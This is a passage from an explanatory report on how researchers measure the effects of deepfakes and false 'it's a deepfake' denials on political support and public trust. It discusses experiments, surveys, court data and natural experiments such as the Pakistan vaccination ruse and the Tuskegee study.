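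In four of the experiments, the researchers randomly chose whether participants saw no response from the politician or a false denial that the researchers had written. One kind of denial appealed to general uncertainty, with the key phrase "you can't know what's true these days with so much misinformation out there" (quoted in Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024, *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*). The other blamed the politician's opponents to rally supporters. Participants then rated on five-point scales whether they would support the politician, defend them against critics, vote for them and donate to them.

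Both denials worked against written reports. Across the four experiments, the appeal to uncertainty raised support by 0.17 standard deviations and the attack on opponents raised it by 0.21. In the first experiment, 44% of people who read the transcript and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a denial. Partisan loyalty explains only part of this, because the attack on opponents raised support by 0.17 standard deviations among members of the other party, compared with 0.28 among members of the politician's own party.

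Denials did much less against video, producing no significant gain in support in three of four tests. The exception was the attack on opponents in the fourth experiment, which raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. That experiment took place just after the 2022 elections, when partisan feeling may have been stronger. Also, only 8% of its participants had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22% in the first experiment.

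Video may be more convincing than text, but the denials also differed. A politician who denied a written story only had to say it was false, while one who denied a video had to say that somebody had made a deepfake. The deepfake claim may be harder to believe regardless of how convincing the evidence looks.

It is also unclear whether the denials worked by changing what people believed. In the first, second and fourth experiments, denials of a written report raised support for the politician without significantly reducing belief in the scandal. The fifth experiment used a clearer question, whether the politician "really said" the words, and belief fell from 44% to about 36%. The earlier question may have been too vague, but some people may also like a politician who fights back, even when they think the story is true.

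Fact-checking appeared to help. In the second experiment, the appeal to uncertainty raised support by only 0.08 standard deviations, a borderline significant result. The gain almost disappeared when a statement rejecting the politician's claim followed the denial. A fact-check that cancels such a small gain might not cancel a larger one. Participants also read the fact-check immediately after the denial, whereas in ordinary life many people who hear a denial never see the correction.

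### Denials and trust in the media

Compared with silence from the politician, the denials did not significantly lower a combined measure of how far people trusted the media and thought its reporting fair. This held for both text and video. It is good evidence that one false denial does little damage to trust in the media as a whole, but weaker evidence about the effect of years of repeated denials. Trust was also low to begin with. Only 23% to 33% of people who had read about a scandal and seen no response said they trusted the media.

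The third experiment, with 2,996 people, complicates this result. The researchers compared the appeal to uncertainty with an apology and with a simple denial that did not mention misinformation. Compared with trust in the media after the apology, trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after the appeal to uncertainty and 0.09 lower after the simple denial. The researchers suggest that an apology may raise trust by confirming that the journalists were right. In that case, a liar withholds a confirmation that would have raised trust in the press, but does not reduce the trust people already have. A survey that compared trust before and after the denial would then find no change.

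### A German experiment with unfamiliar videos

Grohmann, Halle and Appel, psychologists at the University of Würzburg, doubted that denials are useless against video. In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, they point out that half of the American videos were somewhat familiar to participants, and that people tend to find familiar information more believable. They therefore showed clips of American politicians to Germans, who were unlikely to have seen the clips before.

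In early 2024, 182 people, mostly students and with an average age of 30, watched a genuine video of one of two state politicians slurring their words during a speech. The video came with a claim that the politician was drunk. A random half then read a statement from the politician calling the video a deepfake, and the other half read an apology.

People who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership ability at about 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.0 for those who read the apology. They were also more inclined to think the video was fake, averaging about 4.7 on another seven-point scale where 4 meant undecided, compared with 3.7 after an apology. For one of the two politicians, viewers were undecided on average about whether the video was genuine even after an apology. Participants saw a definition of deepfakes just before this question, which may have made them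 more suspicious.

The German and American results do not necessarily conflict, because the two studies compared the denial with different things. The American study compared denials of video with silence and did not test an apology for a filmed scandal. The German study had no silent group. In the table, only the result for video and an apology comes from Germany. All figures are in standard deviations, but the American study measured support and the German study measured perceived leadership ability.

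| Evidence | Gain from a false denial over silence | Gain from a false denial over an apology |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.17 and 0.21 for the two kinds of denial | 0.10 |
| Video | No significant gain in three tests, 0.14 in a fourth | About 1 |

An apology concedes that the evidence is real, and admitting to being drunk at work reflects directly on a politician's ability. The 1.2-point gap could therefore arise because the denial raised the ratings, because the apology lowered them, or both. If silence would also have produced a rating of 4.2, the denial did not raise the rating, and the whole gap came from the apology lowering it.

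Grohmann and colleagues also estimated that viewers' belief that the video was fake accounted for only 0.20 of the 1.22-point gap, or about a sixth. This estimate is uncertain because the researchers randomized the politician's statement, not the viewers' belief, but it suggests that most of the gap had another cause.

Trust in the media did not differ significantly between the two groups. However, with 182 participants, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.42 standard deviations, and the American study found a difference of 0.12 between a denial and an apology. The German averages differ by roughly 0.1 standard deviations in the same direction, so the two results are compatible. People who thought the video was fake trusted the media less (a correlation of −0.20), but their distrust may have led them to doubt the video.

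The sample size matters less for the leadership ratings, because the gap was large and similar for both politicians. It is less clear whether voters would react as the participants did, because none of the participants could vote for either politician and hardly any would have had an opinion of either one to defend.

### How much of the gain comes from deepfakes

Both teams refer to the benefit of a false denial as the liar's dividend. But politicians denied true stories long before deepfakes, and some of them got away with it. In 2017, before most people had heard of deepfakes, the American mayor Jim Fouts dismissed recordings of his derogatory comments as "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed them. To learn what deepfakes add, we have to subtract the gain that a liar would have made anyway:

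Dividend = (support after denial − support after silence, when fakes are common) − (support after denial − support after silence, when fakes are rare)

This is a difference of differences. Suppose that support for a guilty politician, out of 100, would be as follows:

| | Silence | False denial | Gain from denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes are common | 30 | 42 | 12 |
| Fakes are rare | 30 | 39 | 9 |

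The denial gains 12 points when fakes are common, but 9 of those points are unrelated to fakes, so the dividend is 3 points. An experiment run entirely in the present can estimate only the first row, and no participant in either country was assigned to a world with fewer fakes.

The closest substitute is the third American experiment, which compared an appeal to uncertainty with a simple denial. If talk of misinformation is what makes a modern denial effective, the appeal to uncertainty should work better. It did, by 0.06 standard deviations, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.167). Schiff and colleagues acknowledge that today's liars may therefore gain little more than past ones did. They also note that simple denials may have become more effective, because people who hear "that never happened" can now think of deepfakes without prompting. If so, the comparison would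 underestimate the liar's dividend.

The fourth experiment repeated the first 21 months later, after many more people had learned about deepfakes. The gains against text were slightly larger the second time (0.24 and 0.21 standard deviations, up from 0.19 and 0.15). But the second set of participants came from a different survey company, and an election had just taken place, so this comparison does not settle the question either.

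Researchers could instead tell a random half of participants that fakes are common and the other half that they are rare, then show both halves the same scandal and either a denial or silence. This would test the effect of what people believe about fakes, which is what matters to a liar. But one paragraph in a survey saying that fakes are rare might barely change the minds of people who have seen years of news coverage suggesting otherwise. In October 2026, for instance, CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* reported an estimate by the digital forensics expert Hany Farid that half of widely viewed online content is fake.

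The difference of differences also leaves out any benefit a guilty politician gets without a denial. As described earlier, a general warning about deepfakes made more people call a genuine clip of Mitt Romney fake, though Romney had denied nothing. Suppose such suspicion raises support after silence from 30 to 35 when fakes are common. The denial then gains only 42 − 35 = 7 points, so the dividend is 7 − 9 = −2, even though the politician who lies ends up with 42 points instead of 39. A full account of how fakes help guilty people would include both the dividend and the change in support after silence.

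### Denials in court and in wartime

In recent court cases, the audience could ask questions and look for other evidence. In *Burnley v. Valentin*, a Virginia case from March 2026, Burnley had settled a dispute with his neighbours and the police. One neighbour, Walburn, then accused him of breaking the settlement by phoning Walburn's new employer under a false name and insulting him. Burnley argued that the recording was of someone else or that AI had cloned his voice.

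The judge ruled that the recording was authentic (eDiscovery Today, *Audio Recording is Authentic, Rules Court, Rejecting Deepfake Claims*, 2026). A manager at the company swore that the court had an exact copy of the call. Walburn swore that he knew the voice, and the caller had also known where Walburn parked his truck. Burnley declined to testify that the voice was not his, and the judge ordered him to pay Walburn's legal costs under the settlement.

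A false denial can also damage the credibility of whoever makes it. The law student Audrey Mitchell describes a case against the company Dfinity in which lawyers claimed that videos of their own colleague were deepfakes. The court took the claim as a sign that their firm was putting its own interests above its clients'.

Public arguments about whether evidence is fake rarely end with a ruling. In the Netanyahu case of March 2026, a post about his supposed sixth finger received nearly five million views, according to the AFP report *What's real anymore?* (Chopra, 2026). Researchers quickly explained that a trick of the light had made part of his palm look like a finger. After the café video, some people pointed to an AI detection tool that rated it "96.9 percent AI-generated", although other tools disagreed. Netanyahu then posted another video, with the US ambassador, and people began comparing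 the shape of his ears with how they looked in older pictures.

Tuquero reports that a company co-founded by Farid found no sign of AI in the café video, while two researchers at Northwestern University got mixed results from their own analysis. So even expert checks can leave doubters something to cite. The rumour's persistence is compatible with the American finding that a fact-check cancels the gain from a denial, because people who post about a conspiracy are not a random sample, and nobody counted the viewers whom the explanations convinced.

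The case also differs from the usual liar's dividend because Netanyahu was trying to prove that the footage was real. Outsiders called it fake, and their claim hurt him. Public suspicion of video can therefore harm honest people as well as help liars.

Wartime claims can also be too broad to classify as true or false. Chopra quotes a post by President Trump saying that burning buildings and ships in footage of the war with Iran were "FAKE NEWS, generated by AI". Some of the footage in circulation was fake. By April, AFP had published more than 500 debunks of false information about the war, and between a fifth and a quarter of them involved AI. These fakes make a blanket denial more plausible, even when it covers genuine footage, and the speaker does not have to name any particular video.

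### From one denial to a whole population

Estimating the harm to society takes the same kind of multiplication as for the vaccine stories on Facebook, with the number of denials added:

Total effect = number of false denials × people who hear each one × average change per person

Suppose that politicians make 40 false denials a year, that 500,000 voters hear each one, and that 2 in every 100 of those voters keep supporting a guilty politician as a result. That makes 40 × 500,000 × 0.02 = 400,000 cases of support that a scandal would otherwise have ended. If three-quarters of these would have happened even when fakes were rare, deepfakes account for the remaining 100,000. Changing any one of these assumptions could make the answer ten times larger or smaller, and nobody has good figures for how many false denials politicians make or how many voters hear each one. The Political Deepfakes Incidents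 Database tracks deepfakes, not false claims that real recordings are deepfakes.

Courts provide better figures on frequency. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, asked judges whether anyone had challenged audio or video evidence before them as a deepfake. Only 15 of 931 judges said yes, and two-thirds of those had seen only one such challenge in 2024 and 2025, according to Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges*. Fewer than half of the judges surveyed responded, and the survey did not cover state courts, where the Iowa man described earlier made his claim. Still, if false denials were very common in federal courts, many more judges would have noticed.

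The survey also counted honest challenges along with false ones, and honest challenges can matter. In one Texas case, an informant gave prosecutors fabricated recordings that led to the indictment of an innocent person. A rule that stopped people from calling evidence fake would have protected the informant. This is a reason to count true and false denials separately, even though someone must then establish which recordings are genuine.

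People do falsely call evidence fake in court, but judges have not accepted these claims, according to Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal scholar at Stanford, whose view is reported in Starling Lab's *This Isn't Our First Rodeo* (2026). Of the judges who had never seen a deepfake challenge, 82% said they would require the challenger to offer some initial support. The committee that advises on federal evidence rules has drafted a rule with a similar requirement but has not adopted it. According to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, the committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether such a rule is necessary.

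Even after a judge admits a recording, jurors decide how much to believe it. CU Boulder (2025) quotes a researcher who fears that jurors will give "little or no weight to authentic footage" if lawyers keep calling it fake. Pfefferkorn worries that jurors may come to expect the digital proof of origin that some expensive cameras attach to their pictures. They might then doubt genuine recordings from people who own only an ordinary phone. If so, an average success rate would not show that false denials work best against poorer witnesses.

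Falsely calling evidence fake can work without persuading anyone. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), which discusses the International Criminal Court, points out that a false claim of fabrication can delay a trial and force the other side to pay for experts. A commander accused of giving an unlawful order could gain months by calling a recording of the order fake, even if every judge believed it was real. Surveys of belief and support do not measure these delays and expenses.

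The effect on misconduct itself is the hardest to estimate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 officials take bribes, and 10 more do so because they expect to be able to call any video a deepfake. Those 10 bribes harm the public even if no recording ever appears. The effect depends on what officials expect the public to believe, but both research teams questioned only members of the public, after the misconduct had taken place. Counting exposed scandals would not measure the effect either, because easier denials could increase misconduct while reducing the number of successful exposures.

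## Tracking trust in whole populations with surveys and natural experiments

Experiments on volunteers cannot show whether a whole country has become less trusting over several years. Researchers can measure this by asking the public the same question year after year. They can also look for an event that exposed some places to a deception more than others, and compare what happened next. Long-running surveys show a large loss of trust, but most of it came before generative AI. Two studies of deceptions that came to light suggest that lost trust can lead to deaths, but researchers can rarely make the same kind of comparison for AI.

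### Repeated surveys and panels

In a repeated survey, researchers ask a new sample of people the same question each time, while in a panel they ask the same people again. The longest American record of social trust comes from a repeated survey, the General Social Survey (GSS), which the research organisation NORC has run since 1972. Its standard trust question offers two answers, that most people can be trusted or that "you can't be too careful".

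Repeated surveys and panels can give different results for the same period. Silver, Keeter and colleagues (2025), in *Americans’ Trust in One Another*, found that each recent generation of Americans has been less trusting than the one before. National trust can therefore fall as older people die and younger ones reach adulthood, even if nobody changes their mind. A repeated survey detects that fall, but a panel misses it unless researchers keep adding young people. Only a panel, however, shows which individuals' trust changed.

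Pew Research Center's *Methodology* describes a panel of 4,451 Americans who said in March 2020 and again in February 2025 whether most people can be trusted. About 73% gave the same answer both times, 14% went from distrust to trust, and 11% went the other way. Surveys of different people each time would have shown only the net gain of 3 points. The panel also showed that people who did not live comfortably were more likely to lose trust than those who did. Researchers could use a panel to check whether people who come across many deepfakes lose more trust than others, but such people probably differ in other ways, such as how much time they spend online.

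Some changes in a panel's answers are not changes in trust. A person torn between the two answers may choose one in 2020 and the other in 2025 without becoming any more or less trusting.

### Which declines began before generative AI

The polling company Gallup asks Americans how much they trust newspapers, television and radio to report the news fully, accurately and fairly. According to *Trust in Media at New Low of 28% in U.S*, the share with a great deal or a fair amount of trust was between 68% and 72% in the 1970s, 53% in 1997 and 44% in 2004. *Americans' Trust in Media Remains at Trend Low* gives 32% for both 2016, six years before ChatGPT's release, and 2023. The share fell to a record low of 28% in 2025 and recovered to 33% in September 2026. Trust is therefore about where it was ten years ago, and nearly all of the decline came before generative AI.

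The recent recovery in media trust shows how easily politics can hide any effect of AI. *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback* (Fischer, 2026) reports that trust among Republicans rose from 8% to 22% in a year, while trust among Democrats fell from 51% to 50%. If Republicans are about 30% of adults, their 14-point rise accounts for about 4 of the 5 points gained nationally. Gallup's own report, *U.S. Media Trust* (Saad, 2026), also attributes the rise mainly to Republicans. The recovery came in the same year as the rumour about Netanyahu's death and the flood of AI-generated campaign ads. Trust might have risen further without AI, so the recovery does not show that AI did no harm.

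The Reuters Institute at Oxford asks people in 48 markets whether they can trust most news most of the time. The share who agreed fell to 37% in 2026, the lowest since 2015, according to The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026). In the same survey, social media and video networks overtook news organisations' own websites and apps as the most widely used source of online news.

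That change in habits could lower the trust figure by itself. For example, people might trust 60% of what they read on news sites and 30% of what they see on social media. If they get 70% of their news from news sites and the rest from social media, they trust 51% of it overall. If the share from news sites drops to 50%, they trust 45% overall, even though their trust in each source hasn't changed.

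eolas Magazine's *Trust in the news falls* reports that the share of Irish people who trust the news fell from 51% to 42% in a year, and that only the Philippines had a larger drop. The Reuters Institute's *Ireland* (2026) says that anxieties about AI grew over the same period. One possible cause is a deepfake, described in Newswav's *UK democracy under ‘immense strain’*, which falsely claimed three days before Ireland's presidential election that Catherine Connolly had withdrawn. But Connolly won, and trust in Irish news brands held steady. The fall in trust in "the news" may therefore reflect what people think of online material in general, as Simon and Altay predicted, or it may have nothing to do with the deepfake. One deepfake in one country, in a year when much else happened, is not enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

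Some declines came after the release of ChatGPT. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) found that between 2024 and 2026 the share of Americans with a great deal or quite a bit of trust in federal government information about health care fell from 26% to 16%. For information about elections and politics, it fell from 22% to 13%. But a new administration took office in January 2025, and a national survey cannot separate its effect from that of AI.

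### Five measures of social trust

The GSS seems to show a steep recent fall in social trust. According to Silver and colleagues, the share of Americans who said most people can be trusted fell from 46% in 1972 to 34% in 2018. Well-Being in America's *The Long Retreat of Trust*, a data essay based on the GSS, puts it at 24.8% in 2024. A loss of 9 points in six years, just as generative AI spread, would be alarming. But other surveys of the same country do not show it:

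| Survey | Choice offered | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSS | Most people can be trusted, or you can't be too careful | 34% (2018) | 24.8% (2024) |
| Pew, large national survey | The same | | 34% (2023–24) |
| Pew, panel | Most people can be trusted, or most people cannot | 52% (2018) | 55% (2025) |
| Pew, panel | Trust most people a great deal or a fair amount | About 60% (2018) | About 60% (2025) |
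| Marquette University | Whether most people can be trusted | 55% (2021) | 51% (2025) |

The Marquette figures come from the Badger Institute, a think tank in Wisconsin. In the table, the share of trusting answers is about 20 points higher when the alternative is that most people cannot be trusted than when it is that one should be careful. This is because people who think it wise to be careful with strangers may still believe that most of them are honest.

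A change in method may explain part of the fall in the GSS. Until 2018, interviewers asked most of the questions in person. In 2021 most people answered online, and since 2022 the survey has combined interviews with web questionnaires. Pew Research Center left the 2021 results out of its trend because of the change. Answers can differ because people present themselves differently to an interviewer, or because the answer options differ. For example, in a version of the question that the GSS has used since 2021 (*trustnv* in the codebook), interviewers could record the answer "depends" only for people they interviewed by phone.

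Comparing people who answered online with people who answered in person does not correct for this, because different kinds of people end up in each group. NORC warns that differences between the groups' answers in the 2022 data "are not true 'mode effects'". The preprint *Mode Effects and Temporal Continuity in the General Social Survey* offers a partial remedy, weighting each group separately so that both resemble the population. The groups are then alike in the characteristics used for weighting, but they may still differ in how trusting they are.

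The absence of an interviewer is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Nearly all of the 36,908 people in Pew's large survey also answered online or on paper, and 34% of them chose the trusting answer. Two respected surveys differ by 9 points on the same question at about the same time. A researcher using the GSS could report a collapse of social trust in the age of AI that does not appear in Pew's data.

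### What "most people" means

People also differ in whom they imagine when they answer the standard trust question. Delhey, Newton and Welzel (2011), in *How General Is Trust in "Most People"?*, compared answers to that question with answers about particular groups, such as family, neighbours and people met for the first time. In 41 of 51 countries, "most people" mainly meant people outside the respondent's own circle, as researchers hope it does. In countries with a Confucian tradition, it meant a considerably narrower group, so a high score there may be weak evidence of trust in strangers.

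The same problem can arise within a country. Sturgis and Smith (2010) asked people in Britain what had come to mind as they answered the trust question. Many said they had thought of people they knew, and those respondents were more likely to give the trusting answer. If cloned voices made someone suspicious of every unexpected phone call, but that person thought of their neighbours when answering, the survey would record no change.

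Questions about the media have a similar gap. Gallup asks about newspapers, television and radio, so a person who has stopped believing any video on social media and now relies on television could truthfully report more trust than before.

### Whether the answers predict behaviour

In *Measuring Trust*, Glaeser and colleagues (2000) tested the standard question on Harvard undergraduates using a game with real money. One player received $15 and could send any part of it to a partner. The researchers doubled the amount sent, and the partner decided how much to give back. Sending money signals trust, and returning it signals trustworthiness.

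Students who said most people can be trusted did not send noticeably more, but they did return more. Students who had done trusting things in the past, such as lending money to friends, did tend to send more. The result suggests that the question may partly measure people's own honesty, perhaps because honest people expect others to resemble them.

Harvard students are a narrow group, and a person may send money out of generosity or a taste for risk rather than trust. Fehr and colleagues (2002), in *A Nation-Wide Laboratory*, played a similar game with a broad sample of Germans and found that some survey questions about trust predicted how much people sent. The question therefore has some value as a guide to trusting behaviour, but a researcher should not assume that a 5-point fall in answers means people act differently.

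Silver and colleagues found modest links between the answers and what people say they do. About 78% of trusting Americans said they would save water or electricity if officials asked them to, compared with 64% of the others. Few people in either group regularly left their homes unlocked. The behaviour is self-reported, so a person who wants to seem a good neighbour may exaggerate both their trust and their helpfulness.

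*Civic Honesty Around the Globe* (Cohn et al., 2019) measured honesty through behavior rather than self-report. Assistants handed in 17,303 supposedly lost wallets at banks, hotels, museums and other public places in 40 countries, and the researchers counted how many employees contacted the owner. Employees did so for 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with about $13. In a later analysis, the same team found that return rates were higher in countries where more people say others can be trusted. Trust questions therefore seem to capture real differences in honesty between countries. This supports using them to compare Norway with Peru, but gives much less support for comparing one country in 2024 with itself in 2026, because any difference is likely to be far smaller.

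### The smallest change that a survey can detect

Even a perfect question gives slightly different results each time, because each sample contains different people. If *p* is the share who give the trusting answer and *n* is the number of respondents in each wave, the margin of error for a change between two waves is about:

1.96 × √[2 × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*]

With 1,500 respondents per wave and trust near 30%, the margin of error for a change between two waves is 1.96 × √(0.42 ÷ 1,500), or 3.3 percentage points. A smaller measured change can't be distinguished from sampling error. The survey would detect a true fall of exactly 3.3 points only about half the time, and would have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall of about 4.7 points. Researchers would need about 16,000 people in every wave to reduce the margin to 1 point. Weighting the answers to match the population usually makes the margins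 larger.

The effects of AI found so far are mostly below that threshold. In the German newspaper experiment, a quiz about AI pictures lowered trust in individual outlets by about 0.05 standard deviations, which is equivalent to about 2.3 percentage points on a yes-or-no question to which 30% say yes. If AI lowered trust by that much across a whole country, a typical survey would probably not detect it in a single year. The survey could detect a loss that built up over several years, but by then there would be more rival explanations for it.

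A panel measures change more precisely than separate samples do, because it surveys the same people each time. If a quarter of 1,500 panel members changed their answer, as in Pew's panel, the margin of error would be about 2.5 points instead of 3.3.

But panels depend on who agrees to join and stay. In Pew's March 2025 survey, 90% of the panel members invited took part, but the response rate was only 3% once Pew counted everyone who had refused to join or had dropped out. People who distrust strangers may be less willing to take part. If that bias stays constant, it distorts the measured level of trust but not the trend, but it could also grow. If AI scams teach people to ignore unexpected letters, calls and links, surveys will lose the people whose trust has fallen most and will understate the decline.

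None of this shows why trust changed, and asking people directly doesn't help much because they often don't know what changed their minds. According to Newswav, 80% of British adults are concerned about political misinformation, and 48% of that group (about 38% of all adults) say it has affected their trust in institutions. Silver and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in which 54% of Americans thought made-up news had a big impact on people's confidence in each other.

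### The CIA's vaccination ruse in Pakistan

To find causes, researchers look for natural experiments. These are events outside the researchers' control that affect some groups more than others, so that the less affected groups can serve as a comparison. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2022) studied one in *In Vaccines We Trust?*

In 2011 the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in the Pakistani town of Abbottabad. A local doctor working for the agency ran a hepatitis B vaccination campaign as a cover for collecting DNA from the people inside. Newspapers exposed the ruse in July 2011, and the Taliban used it in propaganda against vaccines and the health workers who gave them.

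The news reached the whole country, but Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann expected it to do more damage where Islamist parties were popular, because people there were more likely to believe the Taliban. They compared children born too early for the scandal to affect their vaccinations with children born later, in districts with different levels of support for those parties. This method is called difference-in-differences. Some invented figures show how it works:

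| Support for Islamist parties | Children vaccinated before | Children vaccinated after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 60% | 48% | −12 points |
| Weak | 70% | 67% | −3 points |

The estimated effect is −12 − (−3) = −9 points. The method assumes that without the scandal, both kinds of district would have followed parallel trends, so the strong districts would also have lost 3 points. The two kinds of district need not start at the same level.

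Vaccination rates fell by 12% to 20% for each standard deviation of additional support for Islamist parties. If 60 in every 100 children would otherwise have had a vaccine, about 7 to 12 fewer would have had it. The vaccines in the study included those against polio and measles, which had played no part in the ruse. This looks like generalized distrust with serious consequences, because parents turned down vaccines from people who had not deceived them.

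That reading calls for caution because Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann measured vaccinations and inferred the loss of trust. They interpret the decline as mainly a fall in demand, but militants also threatened and killed vaccinators in the years that followed, so some children may have missed vaccines because nobody came to offer them. The comparison also can't fully separate the effect of the true story about the CIA from that of the Taliban's embellishments, since both had most influence in the same districts.

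The method also leaves out any harm common to all districts. If the scandal also caused the 3-point fall in the weak districts, it lowered trust in the strong districts by 12 points, not 9.

### The Tuskegee study

From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service observed several hundred black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, without treating them, even after penicillin had become the standard cure. The men did not know the purpose of the study. The press exposed it in July 1972.

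Alsan and Wanamaker (2018), in *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men*, asked whether the news drove other black men away from doctors. They expected the effect to be strongest among older black men, who had most in common with the victims, and among those who lived closest to Tuskegee. They therefore added a third comparison, between places near Tuskegee and places far from it. For example, if visits to doctors near Tuskegee fell after 1972 by 10% among older black men and by 2% among other groups, the gap would be 8 points. If the gap far from Tuskegee was 2 points, the estimated effect of being close would be 8 − 2 = 6 points. The extra comparison removes the effect of anything that changed visits equally for older black men across the country or for everyone near Tuskegee.

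Alsan and Wanamaker found that the disclosure was associated with more distrust of doctors, fewer visits to them and more deaths among older black men. They estimated that the disclosure reduced black men's life expectancy at age 45 by up to 1.5 years, about 35% of the gap between black and white men in 1980.

That is a very large effect for one news story, and it depends on strong assumptions. The national figure comes from using how the effect weakened with distance to estimate its size everywhere. Health care in the South was also changing quickly in those years, as hospitals desegregated and public insurance expanded. If those changes affected older black men near Alabama differently from black women, white men and black men elsewhere, the estimate would include effects that Tuskegee did not cause.

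Survey evidence seems to conflict with this finding. Brandon, Isaac and LaVeist (2005), in *The Legacy of Tuskegee and Trust in Medical Care*, found that black residents of Baltimore distrusted medical care more than white residents did, but that knowing about the Tuskegee study did not predict distrust. Both findings can be true, because the Baltimore survey took place three decades later and hundreds of miles away, and people can inherit a family's wariness of doctors without knowing where it came from. Still, the survey suggests that many black Americans had other reasons for distrust, including their own treatment by doctors.

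In both cases, a government deceived people through a health service they had to rely on for their safety. These studies show that exposed deception can do wide and lasting damage, but they give little idea of how much damage deepfakes would do, because a false video from an anonymous account doesn't break that kind of trust.

### Why AI offers few such comparisons

Researchers could separate more affected people from less affected ones by district in Pakistan and by distance from Tuskegee. This is much harder with AI, because companies release a new model or video generator in most countries within days, and the news coverage reaches even people who never use it. If trust falls by 5 points everywhere, the difference-in-differences estimate is zero.

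People differ in how much they use AI and how many fakes they see, largely by choice. Younger people use chatbots more than older people. In Gallup's data, they also trust the media less, and the gap in trust between the age groups has grown since the early 2000s. A researcher who compared heavy and light AI users would therefore find that trust had fallen more among the heavy users, and might blame AI for a trend that began long before it.

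Governments occasionally create a better comparison. In spring 2023, Italy's data protection authority had ChatGPT blocked in the country for about four weeks. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared programmers' output in Italy with output elsewhere in Europe. Italian output fell by around half in the first two working days and then recovered, while more Italians began using tools to get around censorship. The ban was long enough to affect programmers' output, but trust probably changes too slowly to respond in a few weeks. Italians could also still see AI-generated pictures and read about deepfakes during the ban.

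Convincing fakes may have arrived later in languages with less training data, which would give researchers a longer delay to study. But Icelandic and English speakers differ in many other ways, and many Icelanders watch videos in English.

### The Carnegie Endowment's four questions

Researchers had done little of this work by the end of 2024. *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Lai, Nimmo and colleagues, 2025), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reviewed 86 articles and reports on the harms of generative AI to the information environment. A little more than a fifth expressed the fear that generative AI would reduce trust in institutions. Only nine claimed to measure any impact, and all nine did so in one-off lab studies, for instance by asking people to tell AI-generated content from human work. The German newspaper experiment, which followed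 readers for months, came after the review.

The review served as preparation for a workshop of 16 researchers and investigators. They concluded that anyone who wants to measure a change caused by generative AI has to answer four questions:

- **Detection:** how can researchers reliably tell that AI produced a piece of content?
- **Baseline:** what was the situation before, against which they will measure the change?
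- **Openness:** is the system closed and well recorded, like a court or hospital, or sprawling, like a whole society?
- **Complexity:** what else influences the outcome, and how can researchers account for it?

Lai and colleagues say that a general loss of trust is difficult to measure because it is so abstract. They say a baseline would have to record both how many people lack trust and what their distrust is based on. For trust in science, they suggest tracking retractions and rejections of academic papers alongside a long-running opinion survey. Researchers could then see whether confidence in science was falling faster than science's reliability.

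Detecting fakes matters less for trust than for most of the harms the workshop considered, because people can lose trust whether or not fakes are common. But researchers still need to detect fakes to judge whether the distrust is justified.

Court records are a more promising source of data. Lai and colleagues suggest comparing acquittal rates before and after the arrival of generative AI in cases where the defence called evidence fabricated. The records go back decades, so they can provide a baseline. However, few federal judges have seen a deepfake challenge, so collecting enough cases could take years. Defendants who make the argument now may also have weaker or stronger cases than those who made it before.

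### What fact-checkers' records show

Fact-checkers' records also show a sharp rise in AI-generated content. *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* (2025), by the British charity Full Fact, reports that the charity suspected AI in four of the fact checks it published in November 2024 and in at least 27 in October 2025. Its *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that AI-generated false content made up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checked by October 2026.

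AI can account for a quarter of fact checks without producing a quarter of all misinformation, because fact-checkers choose what to check. They have good reasons to choose AI fakes, which are often striking, popular and possible to disprove. If 200 of 10,000 false claims in circulation come from AI, and a charity checks 50 of those and 150 of the rest, AI accounts for 2% of the false claims but 25% of the fact checks. Such selection could help explain why Full Fact's share is so far above the roughly 1% that Bengio and colleagues report for content flagged as misleading on social media, although that figure is older and counts different material.

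Selection can also create a trend. If the same charity had checked only 25 of the 200 AI fakes a year earlier, along with 150 other claims, the share would have risen from 14% to 25% even though the number of fakes in circulation had not changed. A rise as steep as Full Fact's probably reflects real growth, because AI tools became much better and easier to use over those two years. But Full Fact says that its comparison of 2024 with 2025 is not a rigorous count. The records could also miss many fakes, including those in private messages and those good enough that nobody reports them.

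Full Fact and the University of Westminster examined 112 pieces of AI-generated or AI-altered misinformation from January 2025 to March 2026, which people in the UK had seen tens of millions of times. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK* classes 41.1% of them as having substantive potential to cause a specific harm, such as unrest or financial loss, and the rest as having little or none. It also argues that more than four in five gave the public further reason to distrust information. The researchers based this judgement on the content and did not ask the people who saw it whether they trusted anything less. They describe their sample as a snapshot.

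A more useful record of lost trust in genuine evidence would be the number of times fact-checkers investigated a supposed AI fake and found that it was real, as with the Netanyahu videos. That number would also depend on which cases were checked, but a rise in it would at least show a rise in mistaken suspicion, which a count of fakes cannot show.

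## Experiments on whole groups, and simulations

Researchers can expose some communities to fakes and leave others alone, rather than rely on existing differences as surveys and natural experiments do. They can then detect a loss of trust among people who never saw a fake but live among people who did. Such trials need a great many communities, and deceiving a whole town raises ethical problems that an ordinary trial avoids.

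### Randomizing whole communities

Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, explains the idea with two imaginary trials in high schools. In the first, researchers pick one social media user from each school and ask some of these students to quit for three weeks. In the second, they ask every student in some schools to quit and leave the other schools alone. Unlike a student whose whole school has quit, a student who quits alone still has friends who show her posts, or who would rather be online than meet her. Felton compares her to someone who gives up smoking in a badly ventilated building full of smokers. Quitting could therefore have a small benefit in the first trial and a large one in the second.

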